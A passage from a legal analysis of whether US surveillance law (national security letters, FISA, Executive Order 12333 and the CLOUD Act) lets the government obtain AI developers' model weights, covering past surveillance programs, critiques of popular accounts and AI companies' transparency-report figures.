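| 18 U.S.C. 2709 | Phone companies and other electronic communication service providers | A customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records |
| 12 U.S.C. 3414 | Financial institutions, a term that covers banks and credit card companies but also car dealers and jewelers | A customer's financial records |
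| 15 U.S.C. 1681u | Credit bureaus | A consumer's name, addresses and employers, and the institutions where the consumer has accounts |
| 15 U.S.C. 1681v | Credit bureaus | A consumer's full credit report and everything else in the consumer's file |
| 50 U.S.C. 3162 | Financial institutions and credit bureaus; for travel records, any business in the US | Financial, credit and foreign travel records of executive branch employees with access to classified information |

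An AI company is most likely to receive a letter under Section 2709, which applies to providers of a "wire or electronic communication service". Unlike FISA's definition of a covered provider, Section 2709 does not mention remote computing services or include the catch-all category that Congress added to FISA in 2024. A developer could therefore argue that it only processes data for its customers, so the FBI cannot send it an NSL. That argument would probably fail for a public chatbot, which many specialists think is also an electronic communication service. If it failed, the FBI could learn who holds an account, when they opened it and what they have paid.

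The financial statute doesn't cover a developer, except perhaps one that handles payments for its users. Such a developer might have to give the FBI those users' transaction records. The FBI could also send a letter to the developer's bank if the records would help an espionage investigation. Those records could show what the company had paid for chips and data center space, but they would not include the model.

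The two credit statutes cover only credit bureaus, and a developer is not a credit bureau. Section 1681v has the broadest wording of the five because it covers "all other information in a consumer's file", but a frontier model is not part of anyone's credit file. Any agency that investigates or analyzes international terrorism can use this section.

Congress passed the last statute, Section 3162, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was caught spying for Moscow. Officials can use it to investigate leaks of classified information, but it covers only people who agreed to such investigations when they got access to secrets. It is the only NSL statute that lets officials request records from any commercial entity in the country, but only about a government employee's travel abroad. A developer that flew a Pentagon official to a conference in Paris might receive a request for the itinerary.

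### Electronic communication transactional records

The main dispute over what an NSL can demand concerns the phrase "electronic communication transactional records" in Section 2709. Subsection (a) requires providers to comply with requests for these records, as well as for subscriber information and toll billing information. Subsection (b), which sets out what the FBI may request, omits the phrase and lists only the four items in the table.

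In August 2007 the FBI asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, whether the four items were only examples. The FBI wanted to read "subscriber information" as any identifying information, such as a date of birth or Social Security number, that a company keeps about a subscriber for its own business purposes.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008) rejected that reading and concluded that the list was exhaustive. The opinion treats the phrase in subsection (a) largely as a drafting accident. In 1986, subsection (b) referred back to subsection (a), but when Congress replaced that reference with a specific list in 1993, it did not carry the phrase over. The phrase still shows that NSLs can go to services other than ordinary telephone companies,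 but the FBI may ask those services only for information "parallel" to subscriber and toll records. A House committee had called the NSL "an extraordinary device" in 1993 and disfavored new uses of it.

The word "parallel" leaves some room for argument. The Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that toll billing records include any record a company *could* use to charge for a call, even if the customer pays a flat monthly fee. AI developers often charge business customers by the token. A log of when an account used the model and how many tokens it used resembles a phone bill, so the FBI would have a reasonable argument for getting it. The prompts themselves are content, and NSLs cover only non-content information, according to AT&T's *Transparency Report*.

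McLaughlin (2016), in *The secret government requests for customer information Yahoo*, reported that the FBI had continued to send letters seeking electronic communication transactional records, which can include email headers and browsing histories, despite the 2008 opinion. In February 2016, then-FBI Director James Comey told a Senate hearing that the FBI needed the right to get these records with NSLs "very much" and called it one of his top legislative priorities. Congress has not granted it. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence Access to Telephone Toll and Transactional Records*, in its April 2026 edition, still has the mismatch between the two subsections. Yet ODNI still lists "other electronic communication transactional records" among the things the FBI uses NSLs to obtain, so the FBI may well be reading the phrase more broadly than the opinion allows.

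The best public example of a broad request is the letter that Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received in 2004. Merrill could not publish its attachment until a federal judge lifted the last of the secrecy order in 2015. In the attachment, the FBI asked for account and billing details, email and internet addresses linked to the account, 180 days of records of merchandise orders and shipping, and finally anything else Merrill considered to be an electronic communication transactional record.

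Even that last item concerns one customer's dealings with a company. Model weights don't record such dealings, so an agent could not learn from them when a suspect logged in. Developers train some models partly on users' chats, and a government lawyer might argue that the weights therefore contain traces of customers' communications. But any chat that could be extracted from the weights would be content, which an NSL cannot demand. The weights also have no part that belongs to the person or account named in the letter.

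### Secrecy and enforcement

The recipient of an NSL must keep it secret only if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Even then, the recipient may tell its lawyers and any staff whose help it needs to comply. A developer's security team could therefore know about a letter, but the company could not tell the press or warn its competitors.

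The older rules permanently banned all disclosure and did not say whether a recipient could consult a lawyer. In *Doe v. Ashcroft*, which Merrill brought anonymously, a federal court in New York found that the ban violated the First Amendment. It also found a Fourth Amendment problem, because in practice hardly anyone could get a judge to review a letter.

Congress added judicial review in 2006 but required courts to accept senior officials' claims that disclosure would cause harm unless the officials had acted in bad faith. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that requirement and held that if a recipient objected to the secrecy, the government itself had to go to court and show a good reason for it. A federal district court in California went further and barred the FBI from using Section 2709 at all, but put the order on hold during the appeal. Congress wrote a version of the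 New York approach into law in 2015, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the revised rules in 2017.

Under those rules, a recipient that wants to speak can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a judge for a nondisclosure order. The recipient must stay silent in the meantime. The judge must grant the order if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms, which is not a demanding test. Someone who knowingly breaks the secrecy rule to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison.

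The recipient can challenge the demand itself by asking its local federal district court to modify the letter or set it aside. The court may do so if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". The recipient can also decline to comply. The NSL statutes set no penalty for ignoring a letter, so the Attorney General would have to ask a court to order compliance. The recipient would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order.

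The public sees little of these cases because the court must close hearings and seal filings as needed to protect secrecy. Companies, including AI companies, may publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad ranges. AT&T, for example, reported between 0 and 499 for the second half of 2025.

### Letters that went beyond the law

Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of NSLs. The reports, published in 2007, 2008 and 2010, are the best evidence that the FBI has taken more than the statutes allow. The first found violations of the NSL statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policies, but no sign of crimes. Sixty percent of the case files examined showed breaches of FBI internal controls. Agents had also obtained full credit reports in a spying investigation, which was unlawful because Section 1681v covers only terrorism.

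The worst problem involved "exigent letters", which were not NSLs. The FBI sent at least 739 of them to three telephone companies to request phone records immediately, before agents had served an NSL or subpoena. The companies had stationed employees inside FBI offices, and the 2010 report found that these employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves for agents to sign. Sometimes they let agents read records off a screen without any paperwork. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". The FBI also made inaccurate statements to the FISA court about its use of these letters.

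The FBI stopped using exigent letters and built new systems to track NSLs. The second report found significant progress but concluded that it was too early to know whether the new controls would fully work. But companies may still volunteer records if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel later advised the FBI in a classified memo that companies could sometimes volunteer certain call records without an emergency.

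The violations described in its account of the audits all involved records about customers. Agents got the usual kind of record without the proper process, or got more records than they should have. Nothing in that account suggests that the FBI used a letter to take a company's technology. But the audits show that legal limits did little to restrain the FBI when the companies holding the records wanted to help.

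### A letter that demands the weights

Suppose the FBI believes that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the weights of the company in the running example. The head of the San Francisco field office signs an NSL under Section 2709. The letter names the company itself as the entity under inquiry. It demands every file containing the parameters of the company's newest model, classifying those files as electronic communication transactional records, and orders the company to keep the letter secret.

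This letter fails because the weights are not a name, an address, a length of service or a billing record. Much of the letter is otherwise in order. The signer has the right rank, the investigation is about foreign spying, and the letter names an entity. The weights could well be relevant to the investigation, and the company probably counts as a provider because it runs a chatbot.

The company's lawyers would quickly spot this and probably reply that the file is outside the statute, citing the 2008 opinion, which the FBI is supposed to follow. The FBI would most likely drop the demand and try something else. It might ask the company for voluntary help, or prosecutors might get a grand jury subpoena.

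If the FBI insisted, the company could ask a federal court to set the letter aside, or wait for the government to sue. The Justice Department would then have to defend a reading of the statute far broader than the one it rejected in 2008, and it would almost certainly lose. It might still be able to keep the letter secret, because the test for secrecy concerns the harm from disclosure and not whether the demand was lawful, so the public might never learn of the FBI's attempt.

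The greater danger is that the company complies. A small developer without a national security lawyer might assume that an FBI letter has the force of a court order, and a larger one might be eager to cooperate. The privacy law behind Section 2709 would not prevent this, because it restricts the disclosure of customers' communications and records, and the weights are neither. For the same reason, a developer that wanted to give the FBI its model would not need an NSL.

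Once the FBI had the file, the developer would have less protection than after a FISA search, because Section 2709 does not require minimization procedures. The FBI could pass the weights to another agency under the Attorney General's guidelines if the weights were "clearly relevant" to that agency's responsibilities, and the NSA could easily make that case for a frontier model. The developer could argue that this sharing rule covers only information the FBI obtained lawfully under the statute, and ask for its file back. But the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left open whether the FBI must purge extra information that a provider hands over.

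## Secret court readings and presidential power beyond the statutes

The wording of these statutes protects an American developer well, but the government has secretly departed from it before. After September 2001, the President's lawyers claimed that FISA could not bind him, and the NSA wiretapped without court orders for more than five years. Starting in 2006, the FISA court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, under an interpretation of "relevant" that the public learned about only in 2013.

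Neither program took a company's technology, but the legal claim behind the first would extend to model weights. The government would find it easiest to act on that claim if the developer kept a copy of the weights abroad. The statutory rules on spying on Americans overseas lapsed with Title VII in June 2026.

### The warrantless program, 2001 to 2007

Soon after the September 11 attacks, CIA Director George Tenet asked NSA Director Michael Hayden whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority. He then worked out what would be useful and technically possible with more authority, which became the basis of the program President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001, according to the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

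The NSA could now intercept calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The same authorization covered other activities that were still classified in 2009. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has posted a fuller version, the *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), and the ACLU's index entry for the report shows that the NSA also took telephone and internet metadata. The President renewed the program about every 45 days, relying each time on a threat assessment that the intelligence staff who worked on it called a "scary memo".

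John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first legal justification. He acknowledged that FISA "purports to be" the only statutory route for this surveillance, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally infringe the President's powers. He considered FISA an optional "safe harbor" that could not "restrict the President's ability to engage in warrantless searches that protect the national security". Nobody else in the office knew about the program until 2003, so no colleague could check his work before then.

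Yoo's successors found serious omissions in his analysis. He did not mention a section of FISA that lets the President conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit.

By March 2004 the Justice Department would no longer certify the whole program. White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales took the renewal to the hospital room of Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was too ill to do the job and had handed his powers to his deputy, James Comey. Ashcroft backed Comey's objections. Bush renewed the program the next day, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey and FBI Director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters, and within a week Bush decided to stop the activities the department thought unlawful. The department defended the rest on a new ground, Congress's 2001 vote to authorize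 military force.

The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005. In January 2007 the FISA court took over supervision of the wiretapping, under orders that let the government decide whether there was probable cause for each phone number and email address. That spring the court insisted on making those decisions itself. The government then went to Congress, which passed the Protect America Act in August and Section 702 the following year.

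### Would the same claim cover a model file?

The program mainly replaced the judge with the President and a few officials. The NSA still looked for suspected terrorists in communications and communications records. But Yoo wrote about "searches", and copying a file from a data center in Virginia is a search. A President's lawyer who accepted Yoo's premise would need only a finding that the country's defense required the model, even without a foreign target or a statute that covers weights.

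*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, another precedent that Yoo left out, is the best answer. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Truman wanted private companies' productive property for national defense, so the case is closer to a seizure of model weights than any wiretapping case is. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress made its will plain in FISA, which makes it a crime for officials to carry out a secret search inside the country for foreign intelligence unless a statute authorizes it. In January 2009 the Office of Legal Counsel also disowned part of Yoo's reasoning, the claim in another of his memos that FISA did not clearly restrict the President.

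A court would very probably reject a presidential order to take the weights, if a case ever got that far. The 2001 program lasted partly because private companies helped. Gonzales told the inspectors general that it was important for those companies to know that the Attorney General had approved, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits over their help. A developer would have much more reason to ask for a court order, because it would be giving up its own most valuable asset rather than its customers' privacy.

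### Telephone records in bulk

The NSA's collection of telephone records began under the President's program. In May 2006 the government moved it under FISA court orders, using the broad version of Title V that Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act had created. The court ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily records of all their customers' calls. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

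The statute required the records to be relevant to an authorized investigation. The government argued that all of the records were relevant because they included terrorists' calls, and the NSA could trace the terrorists' contacts only if it had the full set. The court agreed without writing an opinion to explain why. NSA analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow contacts outward for three steps.

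Judges renewed the orders about every 90 days for seven years. Senator Ron Wyden knew of the court's reading but could only hint at it. In 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. That August, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the FISA court's first full explanation of its reading and noted that no company had ever challenged an order.

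In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges found that the government was storing records in case a future investigation needed them, rather than seeking them for a particular one. The government's theory would also have allowed it to collect everyone's financial or medical records. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and the bulk collection ended in November.

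This program expanded how much the government could collect, but the type of record was an ordinary one covered by the statute, since investigators have long asked for phone bills. The court's 2004 approval of bulk internet metadata collection under Title IV and the order to scan all of Yahoo's incoming email also expanded the amount collected, while the type of data remained ordinary.

Still, the reasoning could be used against a developer. Most of the call records had no value as evidence, and the NSA wanted them because its method of analysis did not work without them. If that made the records relevant, a model that sorts captured messages might be relevant too, and the developer would have a harder time objecting that agents want the model only as equipment. A judge could answer that some of the phone records showed terrorists' calls, while nothing in an American company's weights shows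 what any suspect did. The argument for relevance also has little legal support left, because the appeals court rejected the theory and the broad Title V survives only for older cases.

### Checks on secret readings

The USA FREEDOM Act gave the FISA court a panel of outside advisers. A judge must appoint one when a case presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. A demand for a frontier model would surely qualify. The January 2025 denial shows that the court, with an adviser's help, can refuse a new technique. But an adviser cannot appeal, and has no role if the President bypasses the court, as Bush did in 2001.

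Companies can challenge orders, but the court hearing the challenge may be the one that adopted the legal reading behind the order. In 2014, a phone company asked the FISA court to reconsider its order in light of a Washington federal judge's recent finding that the bulk collection was probably unconstitutional. The court refused. A developer ordered to hand over model weights could at least argue that no court had approved a similar order.

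In 2024 Congress also gave certain members and their staff the right to attend any proceeding of the FISA court and the Court of Review. Grassley and Durbin objected in a letter to the Justice Department that it was trying to limit attendance to four observers at a time and had no authority to rewrite the law. Observers must still keep what they learn secret, and Wyden's warning in 2011 did not stop the phone records program.

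Publication is the most important check for outsiders. Officials must review significant court opinions for release, though Nextgov notes that they may redact sensitive details or publish a summary instead. Since 2024, they have had to complete this review within 180 days.

### The opinion of March 17, 2026

The government met that deadline in 2025. On September 12, ODNI (2025) released the FISA court's March opinion on Section 702 and the procedures the court had approved. It has not released the opinion of March 17, 2026, which approved the program for the year that the surviving directives depend on.

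Wyden had negotiated in April for the opinion to be released by May 15, but the administration did not publish it. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told other senators that the "still-secret opinion" described serious abuses affecting Americans' rights, and directed them to a classified letter with the details. The 180-day deadline passed on September 13. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the opinion was still secret almost two weeks later.

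In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the court objected to analysts using search filters to pull Americans' messages out of collected data without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. As of December 4 the government had not published the opinion, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

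According to WIRED, the opinion concerns searches of data that the agencies already hold, so it probably has no bearing on whether they can obtain a model. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, quotes a speech in which Wyden warned of a separate matter, "another example of secret law" under Section 702 that several administrations had refused to declassify. Wyden said that it directly affects Americans' privacy rights, which sounds like it concerns personal data, not company technology. But nobody without a clearance can rule out a secret reading of the law that helps the government get weights, and the missed deadline shows that officials can keep such a reading secret for longer than the law allows.

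### Executive Order 12333

FISA mostly regulates collection inside the United States. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, contains the main rules for most collection abroad. Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that the order lets agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The order gives agencies no power to make a company hand something over, so an agency that wanted a file from a foreign data center would have to break in electronically, tap a cable or find someone willing to help.

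Both the order and FISA treat a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, but the order has a wider exception. It excludes any corporation that a foreign government directs and controls, whether or not that government admits it. A Delaware developer secretly directed and controlled by a foreign government would therefore be a US person under FISA but not under the order.

The order has two limits that help protect an honest developer. First, it defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations and people, or of international terrorists. An American company's model doesn't fit that definition, and the order has no equivalent of FISA's looser wording, which covers information that "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself. Second, if a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case,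 the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that it is directed against a foreign power or an agent of one before an agency uses it inside the country or against a US person abroad.

Until 2008, the only safeguard for an American overseas was the Attorney General's finding. Sections 703 and 704 of FISA then added review by a judge. Section 703 covered collection inside the United States aimed at an American abroad, including stored data held by US companies. Section 704 covered collection outside the country where the American had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under both, the FISA court had to find probable cause that the target was outside the United States and was a foreign power, an agent of one, or an officer or employee of one.

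The Congressional Research Service lists Sections 703 and 704 among those repealed on June 12. Existing orders remained valid until they expired, but orders under these sections last no more than 90 days, so all of them had expired by mid-September. The Section 702 directives, by contrast, are still in force.

### A copy of the weights in Frankfurt

To run a model close to customers abroad, a developer may have to keep copies of the weights on foreign servers. Whether Section 704 ever protected such a copy depends on where the company is "located", a term FISA does not define.

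If a company is located wherever it keeps its property, the developer was partly in Germany, and until June 2026 an agency would have needed a judge's order to break into its Frankfurt server. The more natural reading is that a company is located where it is incorporated and managed, since a person who rents a storage locker in Frankfurt is not in Frankfurt. On that reading, Section 704 never applied, because it covered only US persons believed to be outside the country. Title III would not have applied either, because it covers searches inside the United States. Congress may not have imagined an American target at home with its most valuable property on a disk abroad.

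The file has more protection in transit. Title I covers the contents of communications that a known US person in the United States sends or receives, if the government intentionally targets that person and a criminal investigator would need a warrant. This is true even if the tap is overseas. An agency that targeted a developer in the United States to record the weights on their way to Frankfurt would therefore need a Title I order, and the court could not lawfully grant one against an honest developer.

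That rule would not apply if the agency were targeting someone else. In October 2013, The Washington Post reported, based on documents Snowden had leaked, that the NSA and its British counterpart were collecting users' messages by copying traffic from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own overseas data centers. If a developer sent its weights unencrypted over a similar link, agencies looking for users' chats could pick up the file by accident. The Attorney General's procedures would then limit what they could keep and share, much as minimization does under FISA.

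The executive order and the Fourth Amendment are now the main legal protections for the copy in Frankfurt. The amendment protects Americans abroad, but the federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that a search there need only be reasonable and does not require a warrant. Secretly copying an innocent company's trade secrets should fail that test. However, the company could sue only after discovering the copying, and no judge would have reviewed the plan beforehand.

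The executive order is also easier to get around than a statute. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed the gist of some classified Office of Legal Counsel opinions. The office held that a President who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and does not have to issue a new one. Whitehouse pointed out that this left Americans abroad with very little protection from their own government's surveillance. Congress added Section 704 the next year, but its repeal has brought the problem back.

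A developer can do more about this than the law does by keeping its newest weights in the United States, or by encrypting any foreign copy that it isn't running and holding the keys in the US.

### The proposal to fill the gap by executive order

On June 5, a week before Title VII lapsed, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Advisor. Cotton and Grassley (2026) asked him to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and find other lawful ways to collect on them. The senators also wanted the agencies to draft a new executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap "in a lawful and constitutional manner".

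President Trump said on June 11 that he might issue an executive order. The next day an administration official told The Washington Times (2026) that Trump had no such plan, because an order would have "serious limitations" and could not authorize new certifications. The Washington Times added that an executive order binds only the federal government and cannot make private companies produce data.

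Cotton and Grassley were worried about losing intelligence on foreign targets, and nothing in their letter suggests taking American companies' property. An order like the one they described could expand intelligence collection overseas and loosen the rules for US persons' data there. It could not lawfully authorize a secret search of a data center in Virginia, because FISA still forbids that. The idea could return in March 2027 if Congress has not renewed Section 702 by then, and the public might not see the resulting order. The 2001 authorization, also a presidential order, stayed secret for four years.

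### What ODNI means by acquiring a model

In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on how agencies should apply their existing rules to AI models. According to Feldman, the guidance does not treat acquiring a commercial model as "collecting" the data used to train it. Taken out of context, this could look like permission to take weights.

A developer may have trained its model on personal information about millions of Americans. Under ODNI's guidance, an agency that buys the model need not treat all of that information as newly collected. The guidance concerns privacy and doesn't give an agency any right to a model that the developer refuses to sell. An agency that secretly copied an American developer's weights would also receive a US company's confidential information. Agencies' procedures generally treat information as collected once the agency receives it, so the limits on US person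 information should apply to the weights themselves.

Agencies that train a model further on Americans' data must still follow the full rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data. Feldman thinks those rules make no sense for weights, which do not store separate records that an agency could find and delete. Feldman expects cautious agencies to buy commercial models rather than build their own.

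## How popular accounts overstate these powers, and what the government used in 2026

Some popular accounts state flatly that US surveillance law covers model weights. Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, a page in an online reference work on AI, has a table of government powers. The row on Section 702 reads: "Applies to all AI inference, training data, and model weights on US platforms". (Inference means running a finished model to answer a request.)

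The footnote to that claim names the statute and describes it in one line, as authorizing warrantless surveillance of non-US persons' data held by US companies. It cites no provision, ruling or legal analysis. The page's longer explanation of Section 702, further down, lists inference queries, fine-tuning data and model outputs as accessible, but not weights.

The wiki's creator has described it as an early experiment written entirely by large language models, at about $3 to $6 for a basic page. The claim could still be right, but readers have no reason to trust it beyond the footnote. The creator also suggested consulting the wiki through another language model, which makes it easy for an unsupported table entry to spread.

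The claim is partly right, because a directive can reach a foreign target's chats with an American chatbot. But "all" is too strong even for inference, since many users are Americans or in the United States. Training data and weights normally belong to the developer, which is not a lawful target either. The page also lists limits on government power, including the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. That rule is more relevant to a demand for weights than any of the page's claims about FISA.

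### What belongs to the user and what belongs to the company

Writers often conclude that because the government can serve orders on a company, it can get anything the company has. Under "soft nationalization", Longterm Wiki discusses a saying that US companies' property is "sort of also owned by the US government". The page acknowledges that this overstates the law, but then counts FISA among the government's tools to "direct US companies".

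The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct companies, for example by making them fill government contracts before other orders. FISA instead makes companies help with surveillance. Phone companies have carried out wiretap orders for decades without the government gaining a right to their switching equipment.

Melious, a German company that sells access to open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), makes a subtler version of the mistake when its article recommends models with "weights you are not renting from a company a US court can compel". Most of the article is careful. It explains that US authorities might obtain any prompt sent to a US provider, and it admits that open-weight models are weaker on the hardest reasoning tasks.

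That may be good advice for a customer worried about losing service, but ownership of the weights doesn't protect the prompts. If a European host runs an American open-weight model on its own machines, the American developer never receives the prompts, so an order to the developer would produce none of them.

*The CLOUD Act Explained*, from another vendor, Open Innovation AI, warns that defense systems such as "battlefield models" become "legally compellable" if they touch US cloud infrastructure. The warning has some basis, since Section 702 arguably reaches a foreign ministry's own model in an American cloud account. But the CLOUD Act is a different law, used in criminal cases.

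Essays on nationalizing AI companies tend to have the opposite problem, because they leave out current law. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier laboratory and openly sets legal limits aside, assuming that the government "can change the rules" when the stakes are high enough. That is a reasonable prediction about politics, but it doesn't establish what the government may do under existing rules. The essay is more useful on the value of a seized model. jhallard describes access to an existing model as "a depreciating asset" that would fall behind the frontier within a quarter.

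### The Microsoft testimony

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Carniaux was under oath when senators asked him to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit authorization. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it."

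Longterm Wiki puts a different sentence in quotation marks: "No, I cannot guarantee French data won't be seized by US authorities". This wording combines the question with the answer and describes a company's compliance with a legal order as a seizure. The quotation appears in the same short list as a claim about model weights in European data centers, so a reader could easily think Microsoft had testified about weights. The senators asked about customers' data. One of their main concerns was the Health Data Hub, a French medical research platform that stores health data on Microsoft's cloud.

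ActuIA, an AI news site, also went too far when it reported that Microsoft had admitted it "cannot oppose" an American injunction. Microsoft can't refuse a valid order, but Carniaux said that its contracts commit it to resisting requests that are not well-founded.

The admission still matters, because no American provider could honestly have given the senators the guarantee they wanted. Carniaux added that Microsoft's published reports showed no European company affected in recent years, but according to Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 disclosed that it had produced a European business customer's content. In May 2026 the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, made a narrower claim under oath, that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities (Assemblée nationale, *Compte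 rendu n° 44*, 2026). Her statement is consistent with the report, since the European customer may have been a private company or in another country.

### The CLOUD Act is not FISA

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. It dominates the European debate, and writers often conflate it with FISA. Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* says the CLOUD Act has "similar provisions" to FISA's Section 702. The law firm DLA Piper's brochure *Algorithm To Advantage* names both laws but describes a single duty to supply data wherever it is stored.

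A French Sénat report adds Executive Order 12333 and states that all three let US authorities force a provider to disclose any communication or information about a customer. The report is right that the risk is to customers' information, but the executive order can't force a provider to do anything.

| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Criminal investigations | Foreign intelligence | Foreign intelligence |
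| Main approval | For content, generally a judge's warrant | Yearly FISA court approval of procedures, with no order for each target | Procedures approved by the Attorney General |
| What it makes a company do | Produce customers' data, wherever stored | Help collect on foreigners abroad | Nothing |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Repealed on June 12; earlier directives remain in force until they expire | In force |

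The CLOUD Act did not create a new kind of demand. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, explains that prosecutors must still follow the older rules in the Stored Communications Act, including those on warrants. De Bilbao told French deputies that any request for content requires a judge and probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a specific, serious crime. An intelligence agency that only wants to run a model has no such crime to cite.

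Longterm Wiki's claim that weights in European data centers "remain subject to US legal process" is true in a limited sense. A developer that rents cloud storage in Frankfurt is a customer of the cloud company, and its weights are a customer's file. A judge could issue a warrant for them if they were probably evidence of a crime, such as the theft of the model. Prosecutors might go to the developer first. Chavez points out that Justice Department guidance from 2017 favors seeking data from the customer rather than the provider.

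If the developer owns the Frankfurt server, no customer's data is involved and the CLOUD Act adds little. Prosecutors would have to use an ordinary tool such as a grand jury subpoena, which also requires a criminal investigation.

A more consequential mistake appears in a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The text correctly describes Section 702 as reaching foreigners' communications and cloud data without individual warrants, but it wrongly states that FISA allows the targeting only of categories of information, not of individuals. Analysts had to choose particular foreign targets within the approved categories. If the French description were right, officials could have named "advanced AI" as a category and collected it from any American company that had it.

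### Secrecy and expired law

Secrecy makes all these claims hard to disprove. PPC Land suggests that Microsoft's reports of no European requests may reflect limits on reporting rather than real protection from surveillance, which is a fair warning about the reports. But the same secrecy rules can cover an order for one suspect's billing records and an order for something extraordinary, so nobody can tell how broad an order is from the fact that it is secret. The NSA's phone records program was far broader than the public knew. That is a good reason to want the secret rulings published, but it isn't evidence that one of them covers weights.

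Longterm Wiki makes a similar leap with PRISM, an NSA program that collected data from companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple both before and after Edward Snowden revealed it. The page says the legal framework behind PRISM applies "equally to AI data". That framework probably did apply to a foreign target's chats, but PRISM gave the NSA users' communications, and nothing on the page suggests that it also provided Google's search software.

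The page also describes Section 702 in the present tense and does not mention the June repeal, though it may have been written before then. Chavez, writing in July, covers both the lapse and the continuing collection in a short parenthesis. The old business-records power is even easier to get wrong, because an accurate description of FISA from before March 2020 would include a power over "any tangible things" that has since mostly expired.

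### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers' reports on government requests are the closest thing to public evidence of how these powers work at AI companies. They list national security demands separately from ordinary police requests, in broad ranges rather than exact counts.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | National security demands |
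|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 0–249, affecting 0–249 accounts |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not on the summary page |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | Latest figure is for 2024: 0–99, targeting 0–99 accounts |

OpenAI's report for late 2025 combines NSLs and FISA requests in one total. Ordinary requests for non-content data nearly tripled in six months, and requests for content almost doubled, according to the newer counts on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

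Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a narrower range but publishes it only once a year, after a one-year delay. It reported 0–99 for 2023. The latest report listed on its transparency page, which was updated in July 2026, covers late 2025 and contains the 2024 range.

Every range starts at zero, so these figures are consistent with neither company having received any national security demand. They also don't show whether either company had a Section 702 directive before the repeal, because both companies' figures combine directives with NSLs and other orders.

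The account figures are more informative. National security demands affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in the second half of 2025. AT&T reported 0–499 FISA demands for content in the first half of 2025, covering 15,000–15,999 customer selectors. A small number of demands can therefore cover many people, but at OpenAI they did not. OpenAI's figure leaves out demands served on other companies. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, so a demand to Microsoft for one of those customers' chats would presumably appear in Microsoft's numbers.

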